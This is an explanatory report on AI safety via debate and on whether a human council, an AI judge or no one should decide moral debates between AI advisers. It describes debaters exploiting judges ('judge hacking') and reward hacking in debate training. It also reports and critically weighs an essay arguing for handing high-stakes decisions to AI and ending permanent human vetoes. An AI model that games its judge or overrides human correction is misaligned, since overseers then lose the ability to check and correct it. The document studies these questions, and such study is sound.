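# Who should judge a moral debate between AI advisers: a person, an AI system or no one

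## How AI advisers debate and what the judge does

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Most experiments since then have used questions with known answers, such as what happened in a short story or whether a piece of code works. But people also ask AI systems moral questions, and someone who distrusts one system's moral advice could ask two systems to debate the question. A person or an AI system must then pick the winner, or the debate must end without one.

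In this report, an adviser is an AI system that argues for a position to someone who has to decide. Experimenters usually call it a debater. The deliberator is the person or group whose moral question is being debated and who will live with the answer or act on it. The judge is whoever or whatever declares which side won.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims, up to a length limit. A judge less capable than the debaters, in the original version a human, reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to favour whichever system said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, so training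 pushes each system to maximise its own chance of winning. The two systems may open with the same answer, whereas in many later experiments the researchers assign each debater a side.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with an example about choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can weigh each point once a system has made it. The central hope of debate, as Irving and Askell describe it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), is that a strong enough judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with. A short exchange can be enough because two strong debaters will each choose their best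 arguments, so the exchange they end up having is evidence about all the ones they avoided. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

The hope has a mathematical analogy in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with modest computing power can solve easy problems alone (the class P) and can check proposed solutions to some harder ones (the class NP), such as a completed sudoku. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, provided the number of turns grows only moderately with the size of the question. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, and it includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

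The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues called it an analogy. Any practical use of debate depends on their central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said that only experiments could show where the claim holds. In their first, very small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest of the image. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and each had to commit to its answer beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

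### A settlement, and why one adviser might not be enough

Suppose a council planning a new settlement must choose between two designs. One would hold a million people with lives barely worth living, and the other would hold 20,000 people with far better lives. On a scale where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, each life in the large settlement has a welfare of 1, and each life in the small one has a welfare of 40.

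Adviser A defends the total view, which says the better outcome has the greater sum of welfare. The large settlement scores 1,000,000 and the small one 800,000, so A recommends the large one. Adviser B defends a view on which an added life counts only by the amount its welfare exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 5, a life at 1 adds nothing and a life at 40 adds 35. The small settlement then scores 700,000 and the large one zero, so B recommends the small one. Any threshold above about 0.2 leads B to the same recommendation.

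Each adviser can point to an awkward implication of the other's view. B can point out that on A's rule, a large enough population with barely tolerable lives would be better than any settlement, however good. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. A can reply that a settler at welfare 4 is glad to be alive and has a life worth living, yet on B's view that life makes the world no better.

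If the council had asked a single adviser, it would have had to worry about steering, which means moving a deliberator's moral conclusions by something other than the merits of the reasons, whether or not anyone intends it. An adviser that favours the total view might describe life in the large settlement warmly, present the threshold view only in its crudest form, or leave that view out. A slant left over from training would be enough to cause such steering, and a council new to the subject would have little chance of noticing it.

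Debate researchers call the one-adviser arrangement consultancy. A single adviser argues for one answer, without an opponent, while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as the comparison condition for debate. In their experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent has every reason to point out that evidence. Adding one seems to help on disputed factual claims, since *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a 10% advantage for human judges who heard two opposed AI advisers over those who heard one.

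Economists had reached a similar conclusion about human experts. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) modelled a decision maker advised by perfectly informed experts who have their own interests. A lone expert withholds a good deal of information. Adding a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, and never helps if their biases run in the same direction. If experts with opposite biases can rebut each other, the decision maker may learn everything they know. But in the working-paper version, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that two extremists are of no value.

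The model does not fit the council exactly, because its experts hold back facts and B has no secret fact about what a barely good life is worth. But the condition on the direction of bias does seem to matter. If A and B run on the same underlying AI model, they can disagree about the size of the settlement and still share a bias about everything else. For example, both might assume that the council should decide by counting welfare, and neither would mention promises the council has made to people who already live on the land.

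Assigning opposite sides also doesn't guarantee an even debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four language models' positions on 145 subjective questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral scenarios, and then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive to the judge, a weaker model, when they defended the position they already held. So if the model behind both advisers already favours the threshold view, A probably starts at a disadvantage. Oddly, when a language model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against a model's own position as better.

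### What the judge's decision is for

A verdict is a declared outcome that ends the debate and that someone is supposed to act on. A councillor who reads the transcript and privately changes her mind has not issued a verdict. The word "judge" covers three jobs, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

One of the judge's jobs is to decide when the argument has gone on long enough. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, after each round the judge could either accept a small penalty to hear more or stop and submit a final probability for each answer. People can misjudge when to stop even when they weigh the arguments well.

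Another of the judge's jobs is to license an action. Irving and colleagues allowed debates about proposed actions as well as questions, and here the action would be starting construction on one of the two designs. The council can license an action without closing the inquiry, for example by approving roads and a water supply that either design would need while the advisers continue debating. A philosophy seminar can do the reverse and declare a question settled without licensing any action.

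The judge's remaining job is to supply the reward that developers use to train debaters. Here, unlike in the judge's other jobs, no inquiry ends with the verdict and nobody acts on it, but mistakes accumulate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and the training algorithm used these rewards to adjust the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the two kinds of mistake do different damage: rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right one only misses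 a chance to reinforce a correct answer.

In the original proposal, debates take place during training and the finished system simply states its answer, so a deliberator may never see the judge. A council that consults such a system gets one answer from one adviser. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected models that predict human verdicts to judge most of the training debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes ordinary use as having the structure of consultancy, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. If the council wants to hear A and B argue, it has to stage a live debate and find a judge for it.

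A bad verdict in a live debate might give one council the wrong settlement. But if the judge used in training has a lean, a tendency to favour one side when the arguments are equally good, every adviser that learned from its verdicts could pick up that lean. If the judge leaned towards the total view, for example, the advisers could carry that lean to every deliberator they talk to. Training also gives debaters thousands of chances to discover a particular judge's weaknesses. Winning by using those weaknesses instead of giving better reasons is judge exploitation, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls "judge hacking". It can happen with a human judge or an artificial one.

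### Questions without an answer key

An answer key is a set of independently known correct answers that researchers use to score a judge's verdicts. Nearly everything researchers have measured about debate depends on having one. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Because they knew the right answers, they could report that judges were correct 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, and they call it an untested hypothesis that their findings extend to fuzzier subjects. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and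 law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while many questions are much greyer.

Engineers can tell the council how many people the local water supply will support, but the council's question also depends on whether a life at welfare 1 makes the world better, which nobody can look up.

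This affects how the debate runs as well as how anyone would mark it afterwards. The holiday debate came down to passport processing times and the digit debate to pixels, which the judge could check or at least recognise. A debate between A and B is likely to come down to whether accepting the repugnant conclusion is worse than ignoring a settler at welfare 4, which is what they disagree about in the first place. A judge who already finds one of these intolerable has more or less picked the winner, so the verdict reflects the judge as much as the arguments. Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2018. They thought someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to give it up.

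A moral question may have a right answer even when there is no answer key. Irving and Askell suggest that the right answer could be the one a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive even that, and no one can run the process to grade a judge. When Carro and colleagues held their debates on moral scenarios, they could record which side won and how persuasive each model was, but they could not compute the judge's accuracy.

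Kenton and colleagues used mathematics in their experiments, but they list value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because developers have no correct answers to train on for these tasks. Without correct answers, nobody can directly confirm that debate works on value judgements.

### Who decides

The council has three options. It can judge the debate itself or appoint a person to do so. It can give the transcript to another AI system and ask which adviser won. Or it can let A and B finish without anyone declaring a winner, and each councillor can draw her own conclusion from the arguments.

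Without a verdict, the council still has to build something or leave the land empty. It can vote on that as usual, but it can't claim that the debate settled the moral question. Irving and Askell allow for ties, and they think an AI system can usually fall back safely on inaction or further human deliberation when people disagree. But here the delay might harm families waiting for a house in the settlement.

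## The case for letting the human deliberator decide

In the simplest arrangement, the council itself judges the debate between A and B. Its defenders argue about who has the right to decide, what a council loses when it takes a moral answer on trust, and where AI systems get their standard of a good answer. They can make these arguments without claiming that councillors judge better than an AI system would.

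### Knowing best and being in charge

Suppose an AI judge declares that A won, so the council should build the large settlement. Suppose also that the judge is right, and is right about moral questions more often than any councillor. To conclude that the council must therefore do as the judge says is to commit what the political philosopher Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

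Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. He breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: there are true standards for judging political decisions, some people know those standards better than others, and their better knowledge entitles them to authority over everyone else. He accepts the first two and rejects the third. So the council can accept his argument without believing that morality is a matter of opinion or that all councillors' moral judgements are equally good.

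Estlund argues that even if the pope really does know God's will, that doesn't entitle him to force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it. On this view, nobody has authority over others without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Many mistaken views qualify, though crazy and vicious ones don't. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the same test to rule by economists or college graduates. Even after researchers control for race, class, gender and religion, a citizen could reasonably suspect that something else about educated people distorts their moral judgement. Estlund didn't claim that this distortion exists, but he thought reasonable suspicion of it was enough to reject their authority.

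A councillor could have the same kind of doubt about an AI judge. If she can reasonably suspect, even without proof, that training left it leaning towards the total view, its expertise can't oblige her to build the large settlement. On this argument, the councillors and the residents they represent keep their standing to settle the question among themselves, though they can still treat the AI system's opinion as evidence before the councillors vote.

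Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. A councillor who loses a vote five to four has to live with a decision she thinks is wrong, just as she would if an AI judge had ruled against her. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" does not make them so.

Democracy therefore needs a justification of its own, and Estlund finds it partly in the quality of democratic decisions. Tossing a coin between the two designs would be perfectly fair, but few people would give the result the authority of a vote. Estlund models democratic authority on that of a jury. A jailer who thinks the jury got it wrong still may not free the prisoner, but the verdict would lose its moral force if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty. So the council can have the right to decide without being the most accurate judge available, as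 long as it does better than a coin toss would.

A harder case for Estlund is a council that agrees in advance to accept the AI judge's verdict. He says that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. If one person asks an AI judge to settle a private moral question, she has consented, and the expert/boss distinction gives no reason to stop her. But a council decides for other people. The councillors who opposed the plan have not consented, and neither have the families who will live in the settlement. The majority could answer that voters elected the council to make decisions, including decisions about how to decide. That answer is much more convincing if the council can overrule the judge and so remains in charge.

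### Taking a moral answer on trust

Even a council with undisputed authority might have a reason not to rely on someone else's verdict. If a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong and you believe her without asking why, you have accepted what philosophers call pure moral testimony. Many of them find this odd, though they see nothing odd in trusting the same friend about whether animals can suffer. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the oddity with an account she first published in 2009. She thinks we should aim to understand why an action is right, and other people's word alone doesn't usually give us that understanding.

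Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. A councillor who understands why the council should build the small settlement can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the right reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. The conclusion also has to be true, since nobody can understand why a false claim is true.

The ability to handle similar cases is useful in practice. Suppose B wins and the council builds the small settlement. A year later, the council could house 5,000 more people there, each with a welfare of 10, without making anyone else worse off. A councillor who remembers only that the small settlement won might vote against the new homes, but one who understood B's argument would see that each new resident's welfare is above the threshold of 5, so the homes would add 25,000 on B's scale.

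Hills also connects understanding with character. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, she denies that his action has moral worth, because he doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right. She wrote in 2009 that the virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*). This is different from merely having access to a compass, as a council would if it consulted an AI judge and obeyed it.

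But the choice matters more for the people who will live in the settlement than for the councillors' characters. If the AI judge were far more reliable than the council, councillors would be self-indulgent to risk building the wrong settlement so that their own actions had moral worth. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Hills concedes that deferring is usually less than ideal but not always wrong, and that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Other philosophers defend deferring to better moral judges more generally.

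Still, residents benefit from the councillors' understanding too. A family that hoped for a house in the large settlement can ask why the council turned it down, and the answer "the judge preferred B" gives them no reasoning to examine or dispute. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) likewise objects to moral deference because people who defer can't justify themselves to others.

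A debate also differs from pure testimony, because the council has heard reasons from both sides, and Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically. The judge adds a view about how those reasons compare. The council has to take that view on trust if an AI judge announces only a winner. But if the AI judge also explains its decision and the councillors check the explanation, they are judging the debate themselves, with the AI judge as a third adviser.

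### Whether a machine can have moral authority

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to machines as a source of moral advice. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken picture of ethics. According to the summary in Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), he holds that ethics is more personal, and in many ways more subjective, than people working on machine ethics usually acknowledge. Sparrow thinks it matters who gives moral advice, whereas figures for the settlement's water supply are equally good whoever reads them out.

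Nikolaj Møller, an ethicist, sets out Sparrow's argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, though he disagrees with it. Sparrow argues that we should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority. He uses the term for a standing that comes from wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness and lets a person stand behind what they say, whereas Estlund uses it for a power to command. Sparrow holds that we recognise those qualities through facial expression, body language and tone of voice. A machine has none of these, he argues, so we can't credit it with moral authority and shouldn't follow its moral advice.

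Møller answers with counterexamples. Readers often judge an author wise or compassionate without seeing or hearing them, and a trusted friend can vouch for a stranger. He also imagines Henry, a shy Christian with a stutter who speaks without authority but has excellent judgement on Christian moral matters. Henry's family are right to follow his advice, so Møller concludes that good judgement is what matters.

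The counterexamples seem to count against the requirement of a face and a voice. They count less against Sparrow's claim, highlighted in BioEdge's (2025) summary, that a life history is important for ethical authority, because Henry and the author have both lived a life. In the same Media Evolution essay, Møller himself lists relevant moral experience as a credential of a good judge, meaning that the judge has acted, seen what followed and learned from it. Writing in 2022, he knew of no AI application with the right credentials. So even on his account an AI judge would have to earn the council's trust, and it is hard to say how anyone could identify a moral expert of any kind.

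In the settlement case, Sparrow's argument supports including people who can speak from experience. A councillor who has brought up children in a cramped flat may know something about life in the large settlement that welfare scores leave out. But most councillors have probably never lived a life barely worth living, so the argument might give more authority to people who have than to the council.

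### Losing practice

The council would lose little practice at making moral decisions if it asked an AI judge to settle one debate, but it might lose more if it did so every time. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people need repeated practice to become good moral agents, and that relying on technology could weaken their moral skills, which she called moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues extend this argument to AI systems that give moral advice. If a system recommends an action without explaining why, and the user follows the recommendation, she gets less practice at noticing what matters in a situation and weighing it. If she later loses access to the system, she will be no better at making moral decisions than before she used it, and perhaps worse.

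Landes and colleagues distinguish between telling and showing. You can tell a friend that it is raining, and she has to take your word for it, or you can point at the window and let her see for herself. They call systems that only tell people what to do authority machines, and systems that help people work out an answer inspiration machines. They favour systems that ask questions, as Socrates did. They add that someone can learn by inspiration even from an insincere speaker. Inspiration therefore suits a debate, since A and B can show the council something true even though each is only trying to win. A judge that announces a winner without giving reasons is an authority machine, and it deprives councillors of practice in weighing the arguments.

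There are reasons to preserve human moral skill even if a better AI judge is always available. Vallor argues that we would be diminished as creatures if we couldn't act justly or compassionately without a machine's help. Landes and colleagues add that moral skill, unlike map reading, is valuable in itself, so becoming better at cooking or driving can't make up for losing it. They also cite Fileva, who thinks everyone has a duty to use their own moral reasoning and that people who always defer are free-riding on those who keep questioning moral authorities. In practice, a council that could no longer weigh moral arguments would also struggle to notice if its judge began to favour the total view whatever the advisers said.

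The argument about deskilling is stronger than the evidence for it. The evidence Landes and colleagues cite is that people who constantly use GPS lose some of their ability to find their way. They say only that relying on AI advice could lead to deskilling in moral judgement. The comparison may not hold, because a driver who uses GPS for every journey hardly navigates at all, whereas councillors make moral judgements every day at home and at work. Delegating a few verdicts might make little difference. Landes and colleagues also mention that professional Go players played better after watching how AI systems play. But those players still chose their own moves, so the finding supports letting AI systems argue in front of the council more than letting them decide.

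Researchers could measure moral deskilling by having some councils judge their own debates for a year while others receive AI verdicts, then asking all of them to judge new cases unaided. The researchers would have no answer key for the verdicts, but they could test some of the abilities Hills describes, such as explaining a decision and applying its reasons to a similar case. Without such results, the deskilling argument gives the council a reason to be careful but no estimate of how much skill it would lose.

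### Human judgement as the standard

Irving and Askell give a reason based on how developers train AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they distinguish training a system to do what people consider good from training it to do what is objectively good. People dispute whether an objective good exists, and developers can't use it as a training target either way, but they can use human judgement. Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and adjusted for differences between groups. Nobody can write all this down as rules, so they propose asking people many questions and training the system on the answers. They can't rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions.

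If developers replaced human judges with an AI judge, they would still have to check its decisions against human judgement. So Irving and Askell propose that researchers study how well people judge debates, select the better judges and train them.

Irving and Askell don't assume that people are good at judging debates. A biased judge may drop the bias once a debater points it out, which improves the judge's conclusions. But if a judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, debaters will learn to confirm it. Debate might therefore help judges above some level of ability and mislead those below it. In a 2018 talk, Askell described this as a threshold of "rationality and goodness", so intelligence alone might not be enough. For example, debater A might tell a councillor who dislikes crowds that the welfare scores already include the effects of crowding. A good judge would then set the dislike aside,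 while a bad one would reward debater B for describing the crowds vividly. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and say they don't know which side of it people are on.

Irving and Askell take the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting as their model for improving judges. Some amateurs in his Good Judgment Project predicted world events better than many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability still improved forecasters' accuracy a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope to find or train similar "superjudges" for debates. They want experiments to test whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another, and whether people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones.

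They also ask whether teams judge better than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five councillors has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one councillor deciding alone.

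When a human judge gets a debate wrong, the procedure is sometimes more at fault than the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which two experts, one of them lying, argued about theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never discovered. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges who assessed it identified the honest expert. Two informal debates are weak evidence about human judges, but a council could easily let its judge ask questions throughout a debate.

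One can accept all this and still want an AI judge. Irving and Askell's standard is what people would conclude after careful reflection, and a councillor at the end of a long meeting may be a poor guide to that. An AI system trained on many careful human judgements might predict it better. Irving and colleagues already expected models that predict human verdicts to judge most training debates, so human judgement could remain the standard while AI systems did most of the judging. But when such a system disagrees with a councillor, it may have corrected for her bias or wrongly predicted her considered view. To find out which, someone has to put the disagreement to her or to other people. The argument therefore supports giving people the final check on the judge, but doesn't show that they must judge every debate. In the settlement debate, that check helps ensure that the judge rewards the answer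 people would accept on reflection.

Choosing superjudges also raises Estlund's question again. Developers can hire whoever judges best to help train a system. But if the council let the three members who scored highest on a judging test make its decision, the other members could ask what made those three boss, just as they could ask of an AI judge.

### Having the right to decide and deciding well

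These arguments support the council's right to decide more clearly than they support its accuracy. Estlund grants that someone else may know better, and Hills grants that some people should defer. The deskilling argument depends on councillors having a skill worth keeping, and Irving and Askell called for experiments because they didn't know whether people judge well enough. A council could have every right to choose, listen carefully to both advisers and build the wrong settlement. Even then, on Estlund's view, its decision could bind the people who disagreed, as long as its way of deciding tends to do better than a coin toss, but none of these arguments shows that it does for a question like the choice between A and B.

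## The case for an AI judge

A council that has the right to decide can still decide badly, so some people would rather appoint an AI system to judge between A and B. They think AI systems can already weigh moral arguments better than a group of councillors, or soon will be able to, and that future residents would gain more from a good decision than from one the council reached by itself.

### Virtue, intelligence and speed

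*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the much broader proposal that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, including what to do with the resources of space. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay doesn't discuss who should judge a debate, but anyone who would let AI systems make such decisions has little reason to stop them from judging one.

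The first argument for an AI judge is that it could be more virtuous than a person. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers build AI systems with moral aims, so Bentham's Bulldog sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or honourable an AI system could become. They think AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. They would probably prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, which they say it isn't. In a judge, virtue would mostly mean fairness and patience. A councillor might own land next to the site, or might stop listening to B after two hours. An AI judge doesn't own land or get tired, though its training may have left it biased.

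Intelligence matters because many moral decisions depend on difficult factual questions. Before the council compares the two settlements, someone has to ask whether life in the large settlement would really be that bad, and for how long. A judge as capable as A and B could notice a convenient assumption in A's forecast without waiting for B to point it out.

Speed is the council's weakest reason to appoint an AI judge. Bentham's Bulldog expects technology to change so quickly that people will have to decide faster than they can think. But a council that will spend years building a settlement can spend another week on the debate. Speed would matter more if a moral question came up during an emergency.

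The essay illustrates the stakes with a disagreement much like the one between A and B, in this case between the total view and critical-level theories. These theories resemble B's view but usually count a life below the threshold as a loss instead of as zero. With the threshold at 5, each life at welfare 1 would count as −4, and the large settlement would score −4,000,000. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a critical-level theorist's ideal world might contain only about 1% of the possible value by the total view's standards, and that the total view's ideal world might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards. Philosophers who have spent their careers on this question still disagree, so Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the public will answer it correctly unaided.

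If there are no moral facts to discover, the essay still recommends AI decision-makers, but their task would be to decide as a parliament would if its seats matched the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's made-up example, the total view has 50% of the seats, critical-level theories have 20%, and person-affecting views, many of which imply that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, have 30%. A's view has the most seats but no majority, so an AI judge might recommend a compromise between the designs instead of declaring a winner. The judge would have to predict what people would think after reflection, which is close to the standard that Irving and Askell proposed for human judges.

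### A duty to defer

Hills thinks that deferring to someone else's moral judgement is usually less than ideal. The philosopher David Enoch is much more favourable to it in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, but argues that, other things being equal, we have a moral duty to minimise our risk of acting wrongly. If a moral expert is less likely to be wrong than we are, deferring to the expert can be admirable and is sometimes our duty.

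Suppose a councillor thinks she has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong design by herself and a 20% chance if she follows the AI judge. Deciding for herself would double the risk of wronging the people who will live there, so on Enoch's argument she ought to follow the judge unless something else outweighs that risk.

Enoch's argument also avoids part of Estlund's objection, because it doesn't give the AI judge authority over anyone. The councillor owes it to the people her decision affects to take the best advice she can get. But she has a duty to defer to the judge only if she has good reason to think that it is the better moral expert. Her colleague may reasonably doubt that, in which case the argument gives him no reason to defer. The argument also holds only if other things are equal. If residents are entitled to an explanation that the council can defend in its own words, the council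 has to weigh a lower risk of error against that entitlement.

### Vetoes and unwelcome advice

As a compromise, the council could let an AI system judge the debate but keep the power to overrule it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts something like this for a limited period, which they compare to the years when a human working with a chess engine could beat a stronger engine. But they reject a permanent human veto, since letting a complete amateur veto the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a similar problem for corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them. Since people are rather bad at strategy and philosophy, a corrigible system would often have to accept corrections from people who are wrong about very important matters.

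A veto can do harm. Suppose the AI judge chooses the better design 90% of the time, the council does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 debates they would disagree about 34 times, and the judge would be right in 27 of those. If the council overruled the judge whenever they disagreed, it would be right 70% of the time, the same as without a judge. With two designs to choose from, a veto helps only if more than half of the verdicts the council overrules are wrong. This can happen because a councillor who can't tell which adviser argued better may still notice that the judge has mixed up the populations of the two settlements.

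Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that people would ignore the moral advice they most need. They point out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and they expect similar indifference if AI systems recommended drastic action to help wild animals. People have already made the moral changes they found easy, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people probably wouldn't bring about the repugnant conclusion even if they learned that they ought to. So if A is right, the council might find no flaw in A's argument and still build the small settlement.

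This argument supports binding the council to the verdict as well as using an AI judge. A council that would ignore A could also ignore a verdict in A's favour, unless it had committed to following the verdict before the debate began. The council's resistance also isn't evidence that the verdict is correct, because councillors who are horrified by a recommendation to build the large settlement would be equally horrified whether the judge had found a moral truth or made a mistake.

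Bentham's Bulldog rejects the objection that binding people to an AI system's decisions would disenfranchise them, replying that elected representatives already decide for voters and that, on several plausible views, what matters about a political decision is how good it is. Estlund would answer that good decisions alone don't give anyone authority. The essay's stronger reply is that human government may leave out most of those it affects. Bentham's Bulldog expects most future minds to be digital and fears that people will neglect those minds' interests. The settlement has a smaller version of this problem, because some of the people who would live there haven't been born and can't vote for the council.

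### Chess has results

The comparison with Carlsen is persuasive because everyone knows he is the better player. Chess games end in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that both sides accept, and ratings summarise the results of many games. An amateur who doubts that Carlsen is better can test this by playing him.

A councillor who doubts the AI judge has no such test. She and the judge may also disagree about what counts as success, whereas Carlsen and the amateur both want to win the game. If the judge prefers the large settlement and she doesn't, she may have overlooked a good argument, as an amateur overlooks a good move, or she may have understood everything A said and rejected the aim.

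Defenders of AI judges can reply that we recognise some moral mistakes even without an agreed way to check moral answers. Bentham's Bulldog asks us to imagine past societies consulting AI systems before making important decisions. The advice might have prevented some of their worst errors, but many would have remained as long as people kept the final say. Few readers would want a slaveholding council to have a veto over an adviser who opposed slavery. Practically every earlier society made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't.

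This reply makes it plausible that a judge could be better than we are. It helps less with choosing one, because we use our own moral judgement to identify the mistakes of past societies, and by that same judgement, a judge that corrected our present mistakes would look wrong to us. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics seems harder to verify than many other subjects, but still thinks there are decent odds that AI systems will eventually solve every difficult ethical question. They suggest asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical skill.

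### Testing AI systems on arguments and dilemmas

Researchers have begun to run tests roughly like this. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rate debate speeches as people do. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 controversial topics, which an earlier team had collected to evaluate IBM's debating system, Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions.

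To compare the models with people, the researchers took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, measured how closely each pair agreed, and then replaced one of the two with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining annotator about as closely as the original partner had, and Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, agreed more closely. Individual raters have quirks, so a model whose ratings are close to the average can agree with each rater more than two raters agree with each other, which may explain this result.

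The models still judged differently from people in some ways. The stronger ones gave lower scores overall and scored speeches by older systems especially low. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. In a further experiment, the five models that Sternlicht and colleagues selected as judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so the higher ratings may reflect better arguments or only tidier paragraphs, since the human speeches were transcripts of recordings.

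The experiment suggests that an AI system could rate A's opening speech about as reliably as a typical annotator. But it measured agreement about the quality of a speech, and an excellent speech can defend a false conclusion. It also left out replies, so the models never had to decide whether B had answered A. The essay's case for handoff depends on AI systems that judge better than people. The experiment can't identify such systems because it measured agreement with people, and a model with a perfect score would share every mistake that the annotators have in common.

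*MoReBench* (2025) is closer to the council's subject. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for its 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how two considerations bear on each other, and a second expert reviewed each set. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid.

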